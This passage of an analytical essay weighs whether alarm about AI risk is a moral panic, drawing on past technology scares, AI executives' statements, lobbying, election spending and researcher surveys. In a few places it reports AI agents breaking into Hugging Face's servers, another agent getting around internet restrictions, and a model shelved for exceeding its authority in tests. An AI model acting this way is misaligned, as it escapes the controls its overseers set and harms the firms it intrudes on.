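A French chemist patented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. American dairy farmers, who risked losing customers, told Congress that it contained the fat of diseased animals and that dishonest merchants were selling it as butter. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at two cents a pound and required its manufacturers to buy a $600 annual licence. In 1902 it raised the tax to ten cents for margarine coloured yellow. The meatpackers whose beef fat went into margarine denied that it was unhealthy, and several prominent chemists agreed with them.

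The farmers were right about the fraud but mostly wrong about health. The federal tax lasted until 1950, long after it was needed to stop merchants from passing margarine off as butter. In the twentieth century, manufacturers started to make margarine from vegetable oils hardened by a process that creates trans fats, which research from 1990 onwards linked to heart disease. The margarine that farmers attacked in 1886 was not made this way, so their case shows that a warning can come true by accident, for reasons unrelated to the original ones.

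#### Leaded petrol

Kayser-Bril recalls that tobacco executives met in 1953 and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. The makers of leaded petrol had used much the same tactic since the 1920s. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell it in 1924. That October, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery died of lead poisoning, some of them after violent delirium. Midgley, who had recently needed a long rest to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the compound in front of reporters to show that it was safe.

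Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons at Harvard, warned that exhaust from leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Neither had a rival product to sell. A government committee reported in 1926 that it saw no good reason for a ban but wanted research to continue. For the next four decades most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, who worked for the industry and held that critics had to prove harm. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Later studies linked even low exposure to lower intelligence in children. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the last country to sell it stopped in 2021.

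#### DuPont and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe gases for refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, who had nothing to sell, calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, dismissed the theory as unproven but promised in advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

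DuPont supported international limits on CFCs in 1986, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year. On 4 March 1988, its chairman still told three senators that the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an expert panel had reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to change sides. It was ahead of most competitors in developing substitutes, and a treaty would force foreign producers to give up CFCs too. The evidence and DuPont's interests shifted in the same direction at about the same time, so we cannot tell from its change of position which mattered more. The hazard was real whatever DuPont's motives were, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

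#### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they judged riskier, and not to do the most dangerous ones.

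The scientists gave up time in a very competitive field, but they had some interest in looking responsible, because regulating themselves might keep legislators from writing harsher rules. Two signers of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen (no relation to the sociologist) and Herbert Boyer, were the inventors on a patent application that Stanford University filed that November, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. James Watson, who also signed the letter, soon decided that the fears were exaggerated.

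Watson was probably right. No one has traced an epidemic to this kind of work, and experiments in the late 1970s found that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. The US government began relaxing its rules in 1979. The weakened bacteria that the rules required may also have prevented some accidents.

| Case | Who warned | What they stood to gain | Who played the danger down | Was the hazard real? |
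|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating current | Edison's company and Brown | Limits on a competitor | Westinghouse | Yes, but better wiring controlled it |
| Margarine | Dairy farmers | Taxes on a competing food | Meatpackers | Fraud was real; the health claims were mostly false |
| Leaded petrol | Henderson and Hamilton | Nothing commercial | General Motors, Standard Oil and Kehoe | Yes, and it was severe |
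| CFCs | Molina and Rowland; DuPont much later | Nothing commercial for the chemists; a market for substitutes for DuPont | DuPont until the late 1980s | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists in the field | A good reputation and perhaps lighter regulation | Watson and some other biologists | Much smaller than they feared |

### What the cases allow

In these cases, who profited from a warning did not show whether it was true. Edison had an obvious motive and was right that badly run high-voltage lines killed people. The dairy farmers had a similar motive and were mostly wrong about health. The scientists at Asilomar had much less to gain than either and overestimated the risk.

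The denials were no more reliable. Westinghouse, the meatpackers, the lead industry and DuPont all had money at stake when they offered reassurance, and only the meatpackers were largely right. Companies that played down the dangers of lead and CFCs kept selling them for many years. So a reassurance from an interested party deserves at least as much suspicion as a warning from one. Five hand-picked cases can't show how often either kind of statement is true.

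Whose product a company is talking about also matters. The dairy farmers and Edison were established producers who attacked a newcomer's product, as Yandle's bootleggers attacked legal bars. DuPont and the lead companies defended their own. None of the four repeatedly warned the public that its own main product might cause a catastrophe while racing to make a more powerful version. Kayser-Bril points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks, and he takes the AI companies' departure from this pattern as a sign of a cunning new strategy. It could equally mean that some executives are unusually worried, and there are too few historical examples to choose between these explanations. The closest precedent is Asilomar, but the scientists there stopped the experiments they were worried about while they worked out the rules.

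The two kinds of mistake also did very different amounts of harm. Americans paid a little too much for margarine for decades, which mattered most to the poor. Lead harmed children in nearly every country, and the damage was permanent. This is a good reason to take early warnings about severe harms seriously even when they are uncertain.

### The scares people remember

Lists of past panics understate how often alarm is justified. People remember Preston's remarks about radio because they now sound silly. They rarely call the early warnings about lead a panic, because the warnings were correct and lead came to be seen as a public health disaster. Warnings that lead people to prevent the harm may be almost entirely forgotten.

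In an invented example, a country has had 100 technology scares, of which 60 were false alarms and 40 concerned real hazards. It prevented 25 of the 40 disasters and suffered the other 15. People remember 30 of the false alarms as funny stories. They remember only five of the 25 successful warnings, and most doubt that those were necessary. Someone who collects famous panics will therefore find 35, of which 30 (86%) were false alarms, although only 60% of all the scares were. A campaigner who collects ignored warnings instead will find the 15 disasters and conclude that people who raise alarms are always right.

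Prevented harms are also hard to interpret. If the ozone layer recovers fully, people who never saw the evidence may doubt that the danger was serious. Asilomar raises the same doubt, though in that case researchers tested the risk directly and found it small. Fears about cameras and drones may have faded because they were mistaken, because laws and manners dealt with the problem, or because people lost some privacy and stopped expecting it.

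A fairer comparison would start with a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and track what happened with each one. Researchers would still have to decide which warnings resemble those about AI. An engineered organism that can copy itself is more like an agent that escapes control than a comic book is, but someone who already thinks of AI as a form of media will choose the comic book as the comparison.

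### Is the alarm about AI a moral panic?

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (November 2026), the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue that it is, though of an unusual kind. They start from the vagueness of the term "AI", which can mean a method, a model, an app, a data centre or an imaginary future machine. People have real grievances about energy and water use, jobs and surveillance, but when they blame "AI" for all of these, they treat it as a single thing that acts by itself. That makes the technology seem as powerful as its makers claim, and helps hide the people and companies who decided how to build and use it.

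The panic Luccioni and LaCroix describe differs from Cohen's in two ways. The leading alarmists are the heads, chief scientists and major investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, rather than bishops or editors. The folk devil is an imaginary version of the companies' own product instead of a group of outsiders. Luccioni and LaCroix think this alarm works as marketing for the companies, supports rules that may burden smaller competitors, and turns political conflicts into technical puzzles that only insiders can solve.

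The paper's point about vagueness is a good one. The protests it describes have featured posters of killer robots alongside figures on how much water chatbots use, and much of the anger in the United States is about data centres. Counting all of this as fear of autonomous machines would exaggerate that fear. But the anger about data centres also weakens the claim that companies are leading a panic, because the heads of AI companies want more data centres and are unlikely to have engineered a movement against them.

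Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds objective harm, but their theoretical paper contains no independent measure of the threat from autonomous systems. They call that threat speculative, but uncertainty about a threat doesn't show that it is small. Their account of who leads the alarm is also thin. They mention at the outset that some of the field's most respected researchers have warned of existential risk, but leave these researchers out when they discuss the sources of the panic. Of the six alarming headlines they quote, two name an AI company or its chief executive, and one cites researchers.

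Luccioni and LaCroix also understate the strongest evidence against their view. In a footnote, they describe the agents in the Hugging Face incident as going online to examine datasets, when in fact the agents broke into the company's servers. Luccioni and LaCroix are right that talk of rogue agents can distract from OpenAI's failure to secure its tests, but the agents' behaviour still needs an explanation. Luccioni studies the environmental impact of AI, which competes with extinction risk for public attention, but that is no reason to dismiss her argument.

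One of Luccioni and LaCroix's recommendations is hard to reconcile with the rest. They praise the Montreal Protocol because governments adopted it while the science was still developing and set up expert panels so they could revise it. But governments were responding to a warning about severe future harm that its critics called speculative. If they were right to act then, uncertainty can't be a sufficient reason to set aside warnings about losing control of AI.

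Concern about AI seems to meet only some of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria for a moral panic. People are concerned, and some are hostile, but mostly toward rich companies that can defend themselves, unlike the teenagers Cohen studied. There is no consensus, since Trump calls the danger a hoax and LeCun calls it overblown. Garland argued that moral panics shared by a whole society were already giving way to culture wars between opposing groups, and the argument over AI looks more like a culture war. For the reasons already given, it is unproven that the concern exceeds the danger. Garland's two additions to the criteria fit fairly well, because people treat AI as a symptom of something wrong with how a few companies run the world, and ask what will be left for humans to do.

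Luccioni and LaCroix report that in early studies people who knew more about AI were less anxious, though they admit that research on how this relates to moral panic is limited. If ignorance were the main cause of the fear, the people who build and study these systems should be among the calmest, and surveys can test whether they are.

Volatility is harder to judge because scientists have worried about machines taking control since at least 1951, which is much too long for a panic, but the burst of public alarm in 2026 could still be brief. If the alarm fades, that won't show that the danger was imaginary. Critcher lists several reasons why moral panics end, including a more dramatic news story and a law that settles the matter only symbolically. Either could calm the public about AI without changing what the agents do.

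## What companies, critics and campaigners said, paid for and gave up

Elites can engineer a panic only if their leaders know that the danger is exaggerated. Some of the best evidence of what AI executives believe is what they said before they had AI companies. Alexander claims that they were already giving "the exact same warnings", but this is only partly true of Amodei.

### Before they had companies

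In October 2013 Amodei, then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to discuss its strategy. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, also took part. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei talked about "potentially world-ending AIs" years before he could profit from the idea. He readily agreed that an error in a system that rewrites itself could distort the system's purpose.

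For much of the conversation, however, Amodei played down the danger. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy by making them smile, then becomes powerful enough to cover the universe with smiling faces instead. Amodei thought such an AI would have "a very brittle model of the world". He suggested that a large fraction of world-ending AIs would fail before they threatened anyone because of some basic mistake about how the world works. According to the summary MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, he and Steinhardt also expected that examining the internal state of an AI that only answers questions would not be too hard.

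In 2017, when Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, he told Jeff Kaufman that the most valuable safety research also helped with current problems, and that people could work on it like any other part of machine learning (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, jefftk, 2017). By September 2026 he wanted the whole industry to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that an extra year or two for safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" (quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, Moran, 2026).

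Amodei was concerned before he had a stake in an AI company, but his concern grew along with both that stake and the evidence. He once expected that understanding the internal workings of models would be fairly easy. He now wants time for that research to catch up, and he may have changed his mind because his own company spent years working on the problem. The 2013 transcript is very hard to reconcile with the claim that he made up the danger to sell a product, but it can't show that he would sound as worried today if he had stayed in biophysics.

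Altman gave a blunter early warning in February 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in a second post he asked governments to regulate it. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts, so his view was not independent of theirs. He was also close to acquiring a stake, because by May he was proposing to Musk that they start a laboratory to compete with Google. They announced OpenAI that December.

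Altman's later statements on regulation changed while his interest in OpenAI remained. He told the US Senate in 2023 that a government agency should license powerful models. In 2025 he told senators that making companies get approval before a release would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he was asking for regulation again. President Trump had replaced President Biden between the first two statements, and the incidents of summer 2026 came before the third. Altman's interest in OpenAI can't explain these reversals by itself, but his sense of what Washington wanted to hear might.

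Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research the next year. In March 2023 he signed the institute's call for a six-month pause on the most powerful models and registered his own AI company, xAI. Musk clearly feared AI before he owned xAI, but a pause would have helped him catch up, and he did not observe one himself.

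### What they asked lawmakers for

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023. In May 2023, shortly after asking the Senate to require licences for AI, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Legislators did not class general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but they gave the models' makers separate duties.

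The paper shows that OpenAI was working privately to lighten a binding law while Altman, its chief executive, was publicly asking for one. It doesn't prove that his warnings were insincere, because someone can fear superintelligence and still think GPT-3 was harmless.

California's SB 1047 was a better test, because it dealt directly with catastrophic risk. The 2024 bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

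| Party | Public stance on extinction risk | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed the 2023 statement | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| OpenAI | Signed the 2023 statement | Opposed it, preferring federal rules |
| Google | Head of its AI laboratory signed the 2023 statement | Opposed it |
| Musk | Signed the 2023 call for a pause | Supported it |
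| Meta | Its chief AI scientist dismissed the risk | Opposed it |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's investment firm | Its co-founder dismissed the risk | Opposed it |

OpenAI and Google warned of a catastrophe but opposed the main bill that addressed it, California's SB 1047, as the interest account predicts. Companies that wanted to use fear to keep out rivals might also have opposed the bill, because it exempted small developers, but they should then have offered a stricter alternative that covered start-ups. OpenAI and Google did not. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a new state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely did so, and Anthropic then cautiously favoured the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it.

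Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. They asked which policy outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, 10 mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned the deference that comes with high status.

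Interviews with 17 insiders can show what they have noticed, but not how often the influence works. Still, their main worry was that companies would get too little regulation, which fits poorly with the theory that companies frighten the public to obtain strict rules. The fear of lopsided regulation fits the distraction argument better.

Anthropic also weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which had committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, because a careful company that stops alone may give the lead to a careless one. But a promise is weak evidence of what a company believes if the company can cancel it when keeping it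 becomes a burden.

SB 813, another California bill, shows why support for a safety law can be hard to interpret. The 2025 version would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damage. A company could have supported the bill because it believed in the danger and wanted inspections, or only because it wanted the legal protection. To tell which, one would have to know whether the company would still have supported the bill without that protection.

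### The September warnings and the replies

Coxon's resignation on 9 September 2026 set off the fullest public exchange so far. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Three days later Amodei published his essay. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, reports that Altman quickly backed Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right."

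Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that AI companies were talking about existential risk again while giving less priority to present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment data firm PitchBook, thought the companies were trying to please investors before going public. He said the largest ones could present themselves as the safest choice and so attract money and deals for computing power that smaller competitors would then not get. This is plausible, but Rolfes offered no evidence that investors had chosen Anthropic or OpenAI because of the warnings.

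Hussain repeats a New York Post claim that the companies exaggerated their incidents, and suggests that they planned the order of their announcements as a publicity campaign. But Hugging Face, not OpenAI, made the first announcement.

Other replies came from people whose financial interests ran the other way. Huang dismissed "doomsday narratives" as theatrics. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In November 2025 the New York Times had reported, in a story he disputed, that he still held hundreds of investments with ties to AI. Hussain also counts Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among those who wanted companies to move as fast as they could and slow down only if they felt unsafe. Meta had set up its own political committees in 2025 to support AI-friendly state candidates.

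Nvidia's interest is unusually well documented. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang lobbied the Trump administration for months before it agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, although none had shipped. Anyone who thinks advanced AI could escape control has a reason to object to such sales. When Huang resigned over a scandal in November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, which reinstated Huang 11 days later.

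Sacks and Huang were therefore at least as exposed to the charge of self-interest as the people whose warnings they dismissed.

### What people gave up

Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023, so he probably sacrificed little income. He did tell reporters that part of him regretted his life's work, an uncomfortable admission about the research that made him famous. Bengio kept his university post, but in 2023 he changed what he worked on. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI, with about $30 million from donors. LawZero depends on concern about AI, so Bengio has a stake in his later warnings, but he changed course two years before he launched it.

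Kokotajlo stood to lose more. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements in 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat and he kept his shares. His refusal is still strong evidence that he was sincere, because he expected to lose the shares at the time.

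Coxon left Anthropic about ten weeks before it sold shares to the public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so Coxon could soon have sold part of any stake he gave up. Nobody has published the exact amount he gave up. His account is not entirely independent of Kokotajlo, who now runs an AI safety organisation and told the Associated Press that he had counselled Coxon before the resignation.

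Most of Coxon's colleagues stayed, but Stoller cites a post in which Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that most employees there agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10%. If he is right about his colleagues, counting resignations greatly underestimates how many insiders are worried. It would also mean that many people are paid to keep working on something they believe has a one in ten chance of killing everyone. They may think they can make the technology safer from inside. Their behaviour is also consistent with a sincere belief that isn't strong enough to make them give up a fortune.

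### Pauses, a shelved model and a share sale

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It paused training again in September when another agent got around its internet restrictions. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

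These decisions delayed work that OpenAI would otherwise have sold, so they cost the company more than publishing an essay would. But they don't clearly show that OpenAI believed in catastrophe, because a company that thought extinction was a fantasy might have made the same choices. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits and lost customers. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product. OpenAI would have given clearer evidence of that belief by shelving a model that behaved well in every test and that customers wanted.

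Altman's decision not to list OpenAI's shares in 2026 could similarly reflect safety concerns, commercial interests or both. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) connects the delay with mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI planned to wait until 2027 to see how the market received Anthropic.

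About 80 of the 261 pages in a leaked draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus covered risks, while fewer than 50 covered business figures. The version Anthropic published in October warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that Anthropic did not think it could insure itself against the largest damages.

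American law requires a company's prospectus to disclose the important risks of buying its shares, and investors can sue if it leaves one out. Lawyers therefore list even risks they think are remote. This makes the warnings in the filing weak evidence that the company was alarmed, and also weak evidence that it was making a sales pitch, as some readers thought.

Anthropic seems to have described the danger of AI more mildly to prospective shareholders in its S-1 than Amodei had to the public a month earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) that the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly, had played down the danger "quite a lot", and was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. If Anthropic believed that fear attracts investors, it would have had reason to emphasize the danger in this filing.

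The warnings' effect on Anthropic's share price is harder to judge. Yeni Şafak reports that the company's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in October, a period that includes the September warnings. But Anthropic's growth was slowing and prices for AI services were collapsing, and either could explain the fall. In November the company sold its shares at $83, above the range it had announced. They opened on 19 November at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Another $26 billion came from a private sale to companies including Nvidia, whose chief executive, Huang, had dismissed Anthropic's warnings.

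On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Outsiders can check whether the company keeps this promise, which is hard to reconcile with its filing. By Mowshowitz's account, the filing says that the industry must slow down together and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. If a competitor takes the lead and Anthropic still holds back a finished model, that sacrifice will be evidence that the promise was sincere.

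Warnings can also create legal risk for developers. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. An executive who has spent years describing that harm in public has made it much easier to prove that the company acted knowingly.

### Money in the midterms

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal rules for AI, and Public First wants stricter ones.

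| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its reporters reviewed official election filings and found that half of Public First's money came from Anthropic. Spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some of these figures depend on the groups' own accounts. Public First supplied its spending total, and the Leading the Future network claimed $125 million when its main committee had reported only $50.3 million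 in direct donations, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The network also includes a nonprofit that can run advertisements without naming its donors.

Anthropic's spending was consistent with its public statements. It paid about $40 million to elect people who wanted more regulation, although it presumably hoped for regulation it could accept. OpenAI's record was contradictory, because its president, Brockman, was one of the largest donors to the campaign against strict rules while Altman was warning about the technology. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but he dropped that plan in September after many OpenAI employees objected.

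The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost the primary in June. Leading the Future had a better overall record, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats, so that record isn't good evidence that its money was more effective.

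Both networks spent much less after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in HR NEWS. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also reported that the groups had largely withdrawn from most general elections. The Intercept's reporter attributed the retreat to how voters felt about data centres and AI. If that is right, public opinion was limiting what the donors could do, which is the reverse of what the interest account predicts. Two committees allied with Leading the Future did intervene late in South Carolina's Senate race, spending $4.8 million, but their candidate lost.

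The two networks together spent about $117 million, while Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election. Political committees try to influence who wins and how legislators vote, and they can usually do this without changing how worried people are about AI escaping control. Their spending is therefore better evidence of what companies want from Congress than of where public concern comes from.

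### Who funds the campaigners and critics

Foundations began spending on the subject long before the campaign committees did. The largest funder of AI safety work has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky, who was at the 2013 meeting, led it for years. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. It also gave $55 million to found CSET, the research centre whose account of costly signals appears above. It has funded the Horizon Institute, which places fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies, and the Tarbell fellowships, which place journalists in newsrooms to report on AI.

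These programmes could have helped spread concern about autonomous AI without anyone saying anything false. A congressional office with a fellow who has studied catastrophic risk will probably hear more about it than one without. The funder also had ties to Anthropic, which could benefit. Moskovitz was an early investor, though he later moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and later went to work there. But Moskovitz's foundation was funding research into these dangers several years before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't explain why the funding started.

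Other donors had no AI company to promote. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute digital coins worth about $665 million at the time. Critics of the focus on extinction also have funders. In 2023 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, with priorities such as democracy and workers' rights. Both groups of donors support people who already share their view of which dangers matter most, and their money can make that view more prominent.

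Anthropic's stock market listing may soon make AI safety groups more dependent on the industry. Mowshowitz explains that the company gives employees a special class of voting shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If much of the pledged money goes to groups that warn about AI, their budgets will rise and fall with the share price of a company they are supposed to watch.

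### Did the warnings weaken political will?

Kokotajlo accused the companies of using up the political will to prevent a catastrophe instead of directing it towards "something good". The charge is unusual because he assumes the danger is real and the public is right to worry. Companies could weaken a demand for laws by publicly agreeing with it and then offering voluntary measures.

Some of what they proposed in September fits that description. According to the Associated Press, they said they would set their own terms for audits and choose particular evaluators. Conrad Stosz, the former head of the government's testing agency, said it was unclear what the companies meant by evaluators working inside their laboratories, or whether those evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluator that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and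 Google, so his organisation would gain if evaluators had thorough access and independence.

Still, there is little sign that the will to regulate has faded since then. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties started a caucus on AI safety. Politicians also used the companies' warnings against them. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mocked technology leaders who build bunkers while warning that their own work could cause human extinction. At the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get people to act on safety, while Yudkowsky insisted that it was hard. Amodei looks closer to being right about public support, though that support has not yet produced a law.

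The main federal bill illustrates the difference. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covered only developers of the largest models. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure.

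After the election, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she also wants audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the country had no comprehensive federal AI law when state legislators and industry representatives debated preemption in Washington on 1 December.

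Trahan's changes remove the part of the bargain that industry most wanted, so they test companies' motives in a way that SB 813 could not. A company that supported federal rules mainly to avoid state regulation now has much less reason to support this bill, but a company that meant its warnings should want it more. If Anthropic and OpenAI lobby for the stricter version, Kokotajlo's charge against them will be hard to sustain.

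## What surveys of AI researchers show

Executives, donors and lobbyists have obvious stakes in how worried the public is. Most AI researchers have less at stake and know the technology. If researchers who work for AI companies were much more worried than the rest, that would support the view that concern follows stakeholder interests. Alexander claims that experts with no tie to a big company are "just as concerned" as those who have one.

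He relies mainly on a large survey. He says most respondents were academics, and over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. This shows that many outsiders are worried, but not that they are as worried as company staff, because he gives no figure for company staff. He also counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

### A median of 10%

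AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the latest round, was published in September 2026, but its respondents answered in December 2024, before the Hugging Face break-in and the companies' warnings that followed it.

The surveyed researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,489 answers had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to Smartmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. Alexander adds that 72% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

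*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the previous round, which 2,778 researchers answered in 2023. Their median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Researchers may have become more worried as models improved, but the real change may be smaller than it looks because AI Impacts uses three versions of the question, whose medians in 2023 were either 5% or 10%.

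In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace reports that the median answers from industry and university researchers in the 2023 data were both at least 5%. This contradicts the idea that only company staff are worried. The two groups may not be equally worried, though, because medians of 5% and 20% would also fit her description.

### Who chooses to answer

About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the 2024 survey, compared with 15% in 2023. With so few people responding, a modest difference in willingness to answer could distort the results. For example, 300 of 900 researchers might think the chance of extinction is at least 10%. If 15% of those 300 respond but only 7.5% of the other 600 do, the survey will include 45 people from each group. Half of the respondents will then hold that view, compared with a third of all the researchers.

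A small study at Harvard University suggests how large such effects can be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. The study attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, though the altered wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

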